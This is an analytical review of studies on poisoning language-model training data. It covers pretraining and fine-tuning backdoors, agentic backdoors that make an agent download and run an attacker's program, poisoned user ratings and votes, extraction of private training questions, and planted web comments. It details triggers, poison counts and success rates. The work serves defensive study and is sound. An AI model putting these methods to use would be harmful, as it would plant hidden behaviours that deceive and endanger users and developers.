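The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in the attack's success when Souly and colleagues targeted post-training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, to comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger and refuse those without it. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

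They fitted a formula to these results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

To keep the success rate the same as n grows, the attacker must keep 0.86^β · ln(n) constant. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln(n) by 1.67, which only three or four more poisoned examples would offset. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so this one describes the range they tested and may not hold beyond it.

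The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

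The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first in Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed almost all of their effect. When the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples worked well at a constant learning rate but failed when the rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs. The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters most therefore holds for poison spread at random through the data, with the other settings unchanged.

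### Why the count might matter more than the rate

No experiment has established the reason. A plausible hypothesis is that clean documents without the trigger do not offset the poison, as with backdoors in image classifiers. Each poisoned document moves the parameters in a similar direction, while training steps on clean documents mostly move them in unrelated directions. The model therefore learns the backdoor after enough poisoned steps, regardless of how many clean steps it takes.

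Souly and colleagues also propose that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. Their own runs suggest that this is not the whole explanation. For the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models, they varied the amount of clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The attack was about equally effective, so clean data seems to dilute this kind of poison very little.

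If the hypothesis is right, the count should matter less when honest data does bear on the behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied such a case. They measured how much random poison, without any trigger, harms a language model's general quality, and found that the damage followed the poisoning rate ε:

(perplexity with poison / perplexity without) − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

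A simple argument gives a = 2. Poison at a small rate ε shifts the trained parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean data is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift raises it in proportion to the square of the shift. One tenth of the poison would then do one hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They attribute this to rare examples that contain much of the useful information. Whatever the exponent, the damage from an indiscriminate attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, so it is still reasonable to find large datasets reassuring against that attack.

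### The claim that 250 documents can corrupt any model

The models behaved normally without the trigger, so popular accounts of the result are misleading when they say that 250 documents can "corrupt" a language model. The experiments also don't support the claims in these accounts that the attack works on any model or that its effect is permanent.

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The leading models are far larger and train on much more data, so the same number of poisoned documents would be spread farther apart. In the 13-billion-parameter run, a poisoned document appeared about once every billion tokens. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 44 billion tokens apart. Training on clean data slowly removes backdoors, so at some distance the effect of one document might fade before the next appears. The results up to 13 billion parameters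 show no sign of this, but they cannot rule it out when the documents are 40 times as far apart.

The experiments also placed all 250 documents directly in the training data. An attacker would have to publish more than 250 on the web, because only some would be included. If each had a 1% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to publish about 25,000 to get 250 into the data.

According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report took the result as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison. The evidence supports this for simple backdoors, but it doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned a model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the same point about backdoor research in general, noting that a demonstration on a model the researchers poisoned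 themselves is not evidence that any released model is compromised.

### Behaviours that take more poison

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Fine-tuning experiments from 2026 give very different counts:

- *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that make a model mention a chosen name or product, but only in certain kinds of task. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data, succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. On other tasks, the effect appeared in under 0.5% of answers.
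- *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so there is no suspicious word to search for. With 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91%.
- *SilentCall* (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to make hidden calls to external tools. In 161 runs, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and most of the successful runs had about 1,000 or more.

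The third study also varied the amount of clean data, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the dataset, they were barely enough to implant the backdoor, and grouping the runs by percentage of poison showed no steady trend. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' results, although their clean data varied a hundredfold rather than fourfold. The clean examples taught the model to limit the behaviour to inputs with the trigger, so an attacker who used more poison than there was clean data would get a backdoor that anyone could notice.

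The most demanding test so far concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that software can check.

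They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path that contains the name "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request without further help from the attacker. They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Sample conversations that showed the agent obeying the trigger worked badly. Ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as if it were a fact worked much better, and gave these results after all the post-training:

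| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first column of percentages because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The second column is closer to the attack success rates reported elsewhere in the literature, and its percentages are much lower. Still, a 4-billion-parameter agent that runs an attacker's program in half of all attempts is a serious failure, and the test prompts used paths that did not appear in the poisoned data. All three models were trained on the same data,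 so the rise from 0.7% to 50.9% is due to their size. Larger models may therefore be easier to poison in this way, although the study tested only three sizes, and results for the two smaller ones varied widely between random seeds.

The poison in that table amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, none of the five models that Hu and colleagues trained ever ran the command. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues, which makes the comparison imperfect. But 2,500 of the short documents, which held slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, did little better. With the rare-character trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in 0.07% of attempts. For 1.4% of prompts, it ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

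These runs do not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for such a behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare characters, the attack succeeded within 32 attempts on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but on 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on two and a half times as much text. The drop looks like dilution, but each result comes from a single run, and three runs of the larger model at the full poisoning rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

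### Which backdoors survive post-training

Users rarely encounter a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor planted in pretraining usually has to survive post-training to affect them. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through post-training, but they did train Pythia with the German backdoor on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This brought the attack success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired its backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. Later papers sometimes cite this work as showing the opposite; Hu and colleagues, for example, list it among the studies in which poisoned behaviour survived SFT and DPO.

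Their own backdoor survived post-training. For the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts was 30% on average after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. SFT strengthened the attack, probably because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models were as capable as unpoisoned ones and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

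These results may mean that post-training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite behaviour. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, removed the jailbreaking backdoor of Zhang and colleagues. Training a model to answer German questions in English likewise contradicts a habit of switching to German. Ordinary post-training has no examples that contradict a false rule about file paths, or that show a sensible answer after a string only the attacker uses. Hu and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that the later training teaches the agent to use its tools but doesn't correct what it learned earlier.

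This pattern is tentative, and one well-known result does not fit it easily. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models. But they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, a much stronger intervention than a few hundred web pages.

The simplest backdoor, a denial-of-service attack, has survived SFT and DPO at close to the scale of 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues used a million malicious tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. However, Zhang and colleagues' poison imitated conversations, which may have helped the attack carry over to an assistant.

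All of these post-training procedures were much smaller than those of commercial developers. Many developers also add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown. To find out, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a developer could plant harmless backdoors in a large model's pretraining data at several rates and check which still work when training is complete.

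## Poisoned conversations and ratings from users, 2023–2026

An attacker who poisons post-training data doesn't have to worry that post-training will remove the effect. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 examples to poison GPT-3.5-turbo this way, but they wrote both the user's messages and the model's replies, whereas a chatbot's users often control only their own messages and ratings.

### How conversations and ratings reach a developer

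Developers get conversations from users in several ways. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned the chatbot on transcripts that ChatGPT users had shared through a service called ShareGPT. Volunteers wrote training dialogues for OpenAssistant. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are collections of logged chats between users and hosted chatbots. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes two settings by what a malicious contributor controls. In direct submission, the contributor can write the chatbot's replies as well as the questions. In hosted interaction, the provider logs the chats, so the contributor writes only the questions.

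Providers also learn from ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early system built on 50 million partial conversations from the chatbot app Chai, with users' star ratings and requests for a new answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta AI can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples, which also gives hearts given maliciously more influence. In a live test, the model trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more hearts. Training too hard for hearts also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

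Han and colleagues knew that some of the feedback was adversarial but did little filtering. They relied on a separate safety score to offset ratings that discouraged justified refusals. Such a score can penalise dangerous answers, but it would probably miss a false claim or a plug for a product. Buyers of labels can compare several people's votes on the same item, but this is difficult with user ratings because usually only one user rates a given reply. Sybil accounts would get round any limit on ratings per account.

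### From a rating to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. In the first, a reward model learns to give the answer a rater chose a higher score r than the one the rater rejected:

reward model's loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. In the second stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point.

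DPO skips the reward model. It uses the change in an answer's probability since the start of training:

s(answer) = log( probability under the new model / probability under the starting model )

DPO's loss = −log σ( β · [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] )

The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single votes instead of comparisons. With f = 1 for an upvote and f = −1 for a downvote, its loss is 1 − σ( f · β · [ s(answer) − z ] ), where z measures how far the whole model has moved. A rating directly changes the probability of the rated answer in DPO and KTO, whereas in RLHF it changes the reward model, which then scores other answers.

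### A backdoor planted with false ratings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) was the first detailed test of poisoned ratings. It used Llama 2 models, which developers have since replaced. Rando and Tramèr considered a malicious rater who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as better. The rater wants the assistant to obey any harmful request that contains the trigger and refuse the rest. They simulated this attack by adding the trigger to some prompts in a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and swapping their chosen and rejected answers.

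Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at picking the harmless answer fell from about 75% to 44% when the prompt contained the trigger, and stayed the same without it. With 4% poisoned, accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell to about 30%. But the finished assistant, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned.

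The reward model is easier to poison because it learns directly from the attacker's labels. In the second stage, the attacker supplies only prompts, not answers or ratings, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer by chance before the reward model can reinforce it. More poison creates more chances for this to happen and makes the corrupted reward model more confident. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest raters often disagree.

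At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack failed after one round of PPO but had some effect after two. It also worked at 3% when all the poison concerned a single topic, murder, although the backdoor then rarely extended to other topics. The assistant trained for two rounds at 3% had processed more poisoned prompts than the one trained for one round at 5%, yet its backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. However, the second round repeated the same prompts, which is not the same as adding new ones, and they did not vary the amount of clean data.

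They also assumed that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and does not check the ratings. Searching for harmful prompts would not expose the attacker, because honest raters also write them to teach the assistant to refuse.

### Later tests of poisoned preferences

DPO might be easier to attack because it has no second stage for the poison to survive. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried the same kind of backdoor on DPO with the same dataset. They still needed to poison 4–5% of the data when they picked comparisons at random, but only 0.5% when they picked them carefully. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% of the data poisoned selectively, and at 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random.

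They chose the comparisons by training a model on the clean data, then flipped the labels of the pairs for which it had the strongest preference. An ordinary rater could not do this, because it requires the developer's model and the whole dataset. Choosing pairs with a different model may not help much either. The best pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% with each other. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study by Wu and colleagues that manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of labels, also specially selected.

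Other attacks promote a name or a product. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) made models mention a chosen name in a positive or negative light by adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of the comparisons for 22 models, using the trigger "What do you think?" The share of answers that mentioned the chosen name rose by 82 percentage points on average for Qwen-1.5-14b, but by less than one point for Yi-1.5-9b. For Llama-2-7b, the rise was 96 points for "Trump" but only 4 for "Tesla". Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable.

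A model can learn a poisoned preference without producing the preferred answer. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO on data with 10% poisoned comparisons taught two models to prefer the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, the attack success rate was only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. DPO raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, but both may remain less likely than a third answer. These results suggest that turning a poisoned preference into actual answers is difficult with DPO as well as PPO.

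Theoretical work treats flipped labels and added comparisons separately. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses attackers who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of flips, and cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need to add many.

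### Changing a model's knowledge with prompts and votes

Most of these attacks require control over the chatbot's answers, which a user of a public chatbot does not have. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not need this control. The user asks the chatbot to toss a coin and reply with either a true sentence or a false one, then upvotes the reply if it is false and downvotes it if it is true.

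The coin toss is useful because a user can upvote only an answer the model sometimes gives, and an upvote changes little if the model already gives it every time. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave the false reply 47% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on the votes. Adding an ordinary question to the prompt, such as "What is a wag?", helped the model connect the false sentence with that question.

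They simulated the votes and used KTO to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. They tested whether the model picked the false answer when offered two options, and whether it gave that answer to an open question.

| Attacker's goal | False or insecure option chosen, before | After | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that a fictional animal exists | 5% | 65% | no effect |
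| Report false financial news | 34% | 81% | no effect |
| Write insecure code | not reported | 53% | 60% |

In the financial-news test, 100 poisoned votes, which one determined user could cast, were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed them with 10,000 honest examples, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. This result fits the hypothesis that unrelated clean data does little to offset poison.

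But choosing a false statement from two options is much less serious than giving it unprompted. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000, the model returned to its original answers on open questions about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack worked better on code, where the goal was to make the model write code that switches off a check on a website's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour the model already has than to overwrite a fact, but they do not report how often it wrote such code before the attack.

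The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The false option appeared in 11% of two-option tests and 5% of open answers, so the paper's claim that the effects are comparable to those of KTO is unconvincing. The paper does not test the attack on a commercial feedback system, which may have its own safeguards.

### Examples that reveal other people's questions

Furukawa and Oprea used poison for a different purpose: to extract the questions that other people had contributed to the training data. A company may want to keep such questions secret, and they may contain personal information. The attack has three steps:

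1. The attacker contributes an ordinary question with its answer, such as a trigonometry problem and its solution.
2. The attacker also contributes an exchange in which a user asks for a question about trigonometry and the chatbot replies with the same problem.
3. After training, the attacker asks the model for questions on many topics and collects the replies.

In the main experiments, the developer computed the training loss on questions as well as answers, so the model learned to predict the questions too. Without poison, an attacker who doesn't know how a question begins has trouble getting the model to repeat it. The exchange in the second step teaches the model to respond to a topic with a question like those in its training data. The model can then repeat other contributors' questions, including those on topics the attacker's examples did not cover.

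The attacker needs to know only what the model is for, not which base model the developer uses. Furukawa and Oprea used similar public datasets to select five topics whose questions most resembled questions on other topics. They made 20 poisoned examples for each topic, 100 in total, and mixed them with 5,040 clean examples, so about 2% of the examples were poisoned.

They then queried the finished model using a list of 416 mathematics and programming topics, collecting an average of 100 replies per topic. After each round, they kept the 80% of topics with the highest average score, where a reply's score was

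−(1/L) · Σ log( probability of each token under a second, small model )

and L is the number of tokens. A high score means that the small model would have been unlikely to make up the reply, so the reply is more likely to come from the private data.

A training question counted as extracted "near-verbatim" if its character-level similarity to at least one reply was above 0.80 for OpenMathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, or above 0.75 for AceReason, which also contains programming problems. The attacker's own questions did not count. The table gives the percentage of training questions extracted from four models released in 2024. In the last column, the attacker controlled only the prompts, and a hosted chatbot wrote the questions and answers.

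| Model and dataset | No poison | 50 examples, submitted directly | 100 examples, submitted directly | 100 examples, hosted chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 1.84 | 4.55 | 6.48 | 2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 2.31 | 2.79 | 2.77 | 2.50 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, OpenMathInstruct | 1.85 | 3.15 | 4.47 | 2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OpenMathInstruct | 2.38 | 8.84 | 8.44 | 3.49 |
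| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 1.90 | 5.85 | 6.07 | 2.14 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, AceReason | 1.21 | 5.97 | 5.53 | 1.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AceReason | 1.84 | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.76 |

With 50 poisoned examples, the extraction rate for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics rose from 2.38% to 8.84% (roughly 120 questions to 440). For Llama-3.1-8B on AceReason, it rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The effect was small or absent for some other combinations of model and dataset. In a further test on Finance Alpaca, a dataset of finance questions and general instructions, poisoning raised extraction from Llama and Mistral but lowered it for both Qwen models.

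The attack was usually weaker in hosted chats. In the direct tests, the attacker's questions came from the same dataset as everyone else's, whereas the chatbot's questions were more repetitive or differed in style. So a real attacker who has to invent questions might do worse than the direct tests suggest.

Adding more clean data did not protect the other contributors. With 100 poisoned examples, the attacker extracted 6.79% of the questions from Qwen2.5-7B when it was trained on 2,500 mathematics examples and 7.51% when it was trained on 10,000, so the number of revealed questions rose from about 170 to about 750. More queries also helped the attacker, who extracted 19.31% of the questions in the standard dataset from the same model with an average of 1,000 replies per topic.

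Poison was less useful for copying the company's model. Furukawa and Oprea trained a copy on extracted questions and the target model's answers, and it performed only slightly better than a copy made from questions extracted without poison. The more serious risk is to privacy, but the experiments do not show how often the attack would reveal personal details, because the test questions were public mathematics and programming problems.

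### Training on the answers alone

A developer can greatly reduce the leak by computing the loss only on the answers. The model still reads the questions, but training no longer rewards it for predicting them. Furukawa and Oprea tested this with 100 poisoned examples:

| Model and dataset | Near-verbatim, no poison | Near-verbatim, poisoned | Same meaning, no poison | Same meaning, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
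| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 1.19% | 1.70% | 1.80% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.93% | 1.07% | 1.21% | 1.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.61% | 0.38% | 1.03% | 1.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.61% | 0.77% | 1.88% | 2.89% |

Near-verbatim extraction rose slightly in three cases and fell in the fourth. The poison still raised the share of questions that the model reproduced in different words. An answer probably retains some information about its question, since a worked solution often restates the problem.

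### Why filters missed the harmless-looking examples

Furukawa and Oprea also tested whether filters could find the 100 poisoned examples among the 5,040 clean ones. They ran three programs that detect unusual text on the questions, on the answers and on both together, setting each program to flag the most unusual 2%. They also asked a language model to judge each example.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

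F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best result came from a detector called CVDD, applied to the answers, which had an F1 score of 0.378 (a perfect filter scores 1). Its precision was 0.369 and its recall was 0.388, so it flagged about 38 poisoned examples and 65 clean ones. Removing these would leave about 60 poisoned examples, and 50 had been enough for the attack on several models. Most of the other configurations found no poison.

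Simply looking for repeated requests might have worked better. The poison had 20 examples for each of five topics and used a fixed wording for the requests, so five requests would each have appeared 20 times. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which would have hidden this pattern. An attacker could avoid such a check by rewording the requests.

The language model judge caught only about 4% of the poison, although its instructions were to keep only solved mathematics or programming problems. A rule that rejects any request for a new question would probably have caught nearly all of it while removing little else from a dataset of solved problems. In a general assistant's training data, the same rule would also delete honest requests from teachers and students who want practice questions.

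## Web comments and real poisoning attempts, up to 2026

People can also add text to a language model's training data without using the model, by commenting on websites. A crawler that saves a page usually saves its comments too. Commenters don't have to buy a domain or time an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot. However, most pages have no comments and developers discard most of the pages they crawl, so the attack depends on the probability that a comment ends up in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this probability by passing planted comments through the software behind Dolma 3, the training data of the open language model OLMo 3.

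### From a comment to the training set

The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

inclusion probability = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they edited only saved copies of pages, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. They then ran the edited copies through the program that extracts a page's text and drops menus and other clutter, followed by the filters.

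| Stage | Share that survives | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extracted text still contains the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the overall probability of inclusion is about 0.13% (0.15% in the paper's introduction).

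The first stage probably overstates the attacker's access, because a page that shows comments may not let a stranger post one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. Graf and colleagues posted successfully to their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings. Their estimate leaves out the moderators and spam filters that real sites may have.

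In another respect, the figure understates the danger, because it applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, while an attacker can choose pages that have comments. For those pages, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The Dolma 3 filters are public, so the attacker can raise the chance further by choosing pages that already pass them. If the comment doesn't change whether the page passes, only text extraction can remove it, and the chance approaches 72%. This assumes that the crawler returns to the page and that the developer uses similar filters.

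The comment seems to have little effect on whether a page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. The filters assess whole documents, so a few dozen malicious words on a good page pass with the rest of it.

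Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page with comments in the crawl, which is unrealistic.

### Why advertisements fail

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, and anyone can buy them. Most fail at the second stage because their text is never part of the page. The page contains an empty slot and a small program. When a visitor's browser runs the program, an automatic auction picks an ad, and the browser loads it from another server.

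Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in its archive and found that 93% were empty placeholders. They found no text ads. They then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. This filled most of the slots, but 76% of the ads were in iframes, separate documents that browsers isolate from the surrounding page for security. Another 5.6% put text on the page, but it was all Google's suggested search topics and stray code rather than text from advertisers.

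These results cover only ads that outside networks distribute automatically. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and other ads that a site's owner places directly, because an attacker would struggle to get these onto enough sites.

### From 250 documents to a number of pages

Graf and colleagues estimated the size of a successful attack using experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider an attack of that size feasible with automated commenting.

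Most of those 190,000 pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. But comments are much shorter than the 250 documents in the original experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied average 50 tokens, using their ratio from elsewhere of 225 words to about 300 tokens. The attacker would need 8,400 comments of that length to match the total text in the 250 documents.

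| Poison needed in the training data | Crawled pages to try | Of these, pages with comments |
|---|---|---|
| 250 comments | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 8,400 comments (420,000 tokens) | 6.3 million | 210,000 |

If the amount of malicious text matters rather than the number of documents, the authors' range is therefore too low by a wide margin.

The 250 documents also taught models a different behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger, whereas the planted comments have no trigger and promote one brand over another. The result for gibberish does not apply to brand preferences, and gibberish is a poor choice for an attacker who has to get comments past moderators and filters.

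Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this step with GPT-4o-mini on four kinds of poison. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but random characters after a trigger survived in only 1.2%. In jailbreaking poison, the harmful answers survived 70% of the time and the trigger only 6.7%, so the backdoor would usually have been lost. Rewriting therefore nearly always removed the random characters, a kind of poison for which 250 documents were enough, but it often preserved the brand claims, for which the necessary number is unknown.

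### How planted comments change a model

Graf and colleagues then trained models on such claims, using three pairs of names: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first name, put 40 in the training data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data. For each test question, they swapped the two names in the answer and measured how often the model gave the attacker's version a higher probability than the swapped one. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

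The table shows the change in percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size. The rates are shares of tokens.

| Parameters | Before SFT, 0.001% poison | Before SFT, 0.1% poison | After SFT, 0.001% poison | After SFT, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
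| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's version 71.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 52.5% without poison. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 2.6 points. With 20 test questions for each pair of names, this gap is equivalent to fewer than two of 60 answers and may be due to chance. The poison in these tests was formatted as a chat transcript, with "User" and "Assistant" labels. Poison without labels, which is closer to an ordinary comment, had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning (−0.3 points).

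Zhang and colleagues, who devised this test, found that planted preferences survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, and it is unclear which result is closer to what would happen in a commercial model.

The table also gives a more relevant estimate than the 250 documents. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% is 520,000 malicious tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. With a 4% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to post on about 260,000 pages to get that many included. The effect after fine-tuning would be about two points, in a model far smaller than those in commercial use.

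The results before fine-tuning fit the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points when 0.01% of its training tokens (260,000) were poisoned. The 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points when 0.001% (about 284,000) were poisoned.

### Attempts outside research

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. It posted racist and sexist messages in reply to users and denied the Holocaust, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune*. Microsoft's first statement said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," which suggests that users had changed the model. The company shut Tay down, and a spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse the chatbot's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for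 Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016). This abuse could have consisted of getting Tay to repeat or imitate users' messages, which requires no training. Neither statement establishes that the messages altered Tay's parameters.

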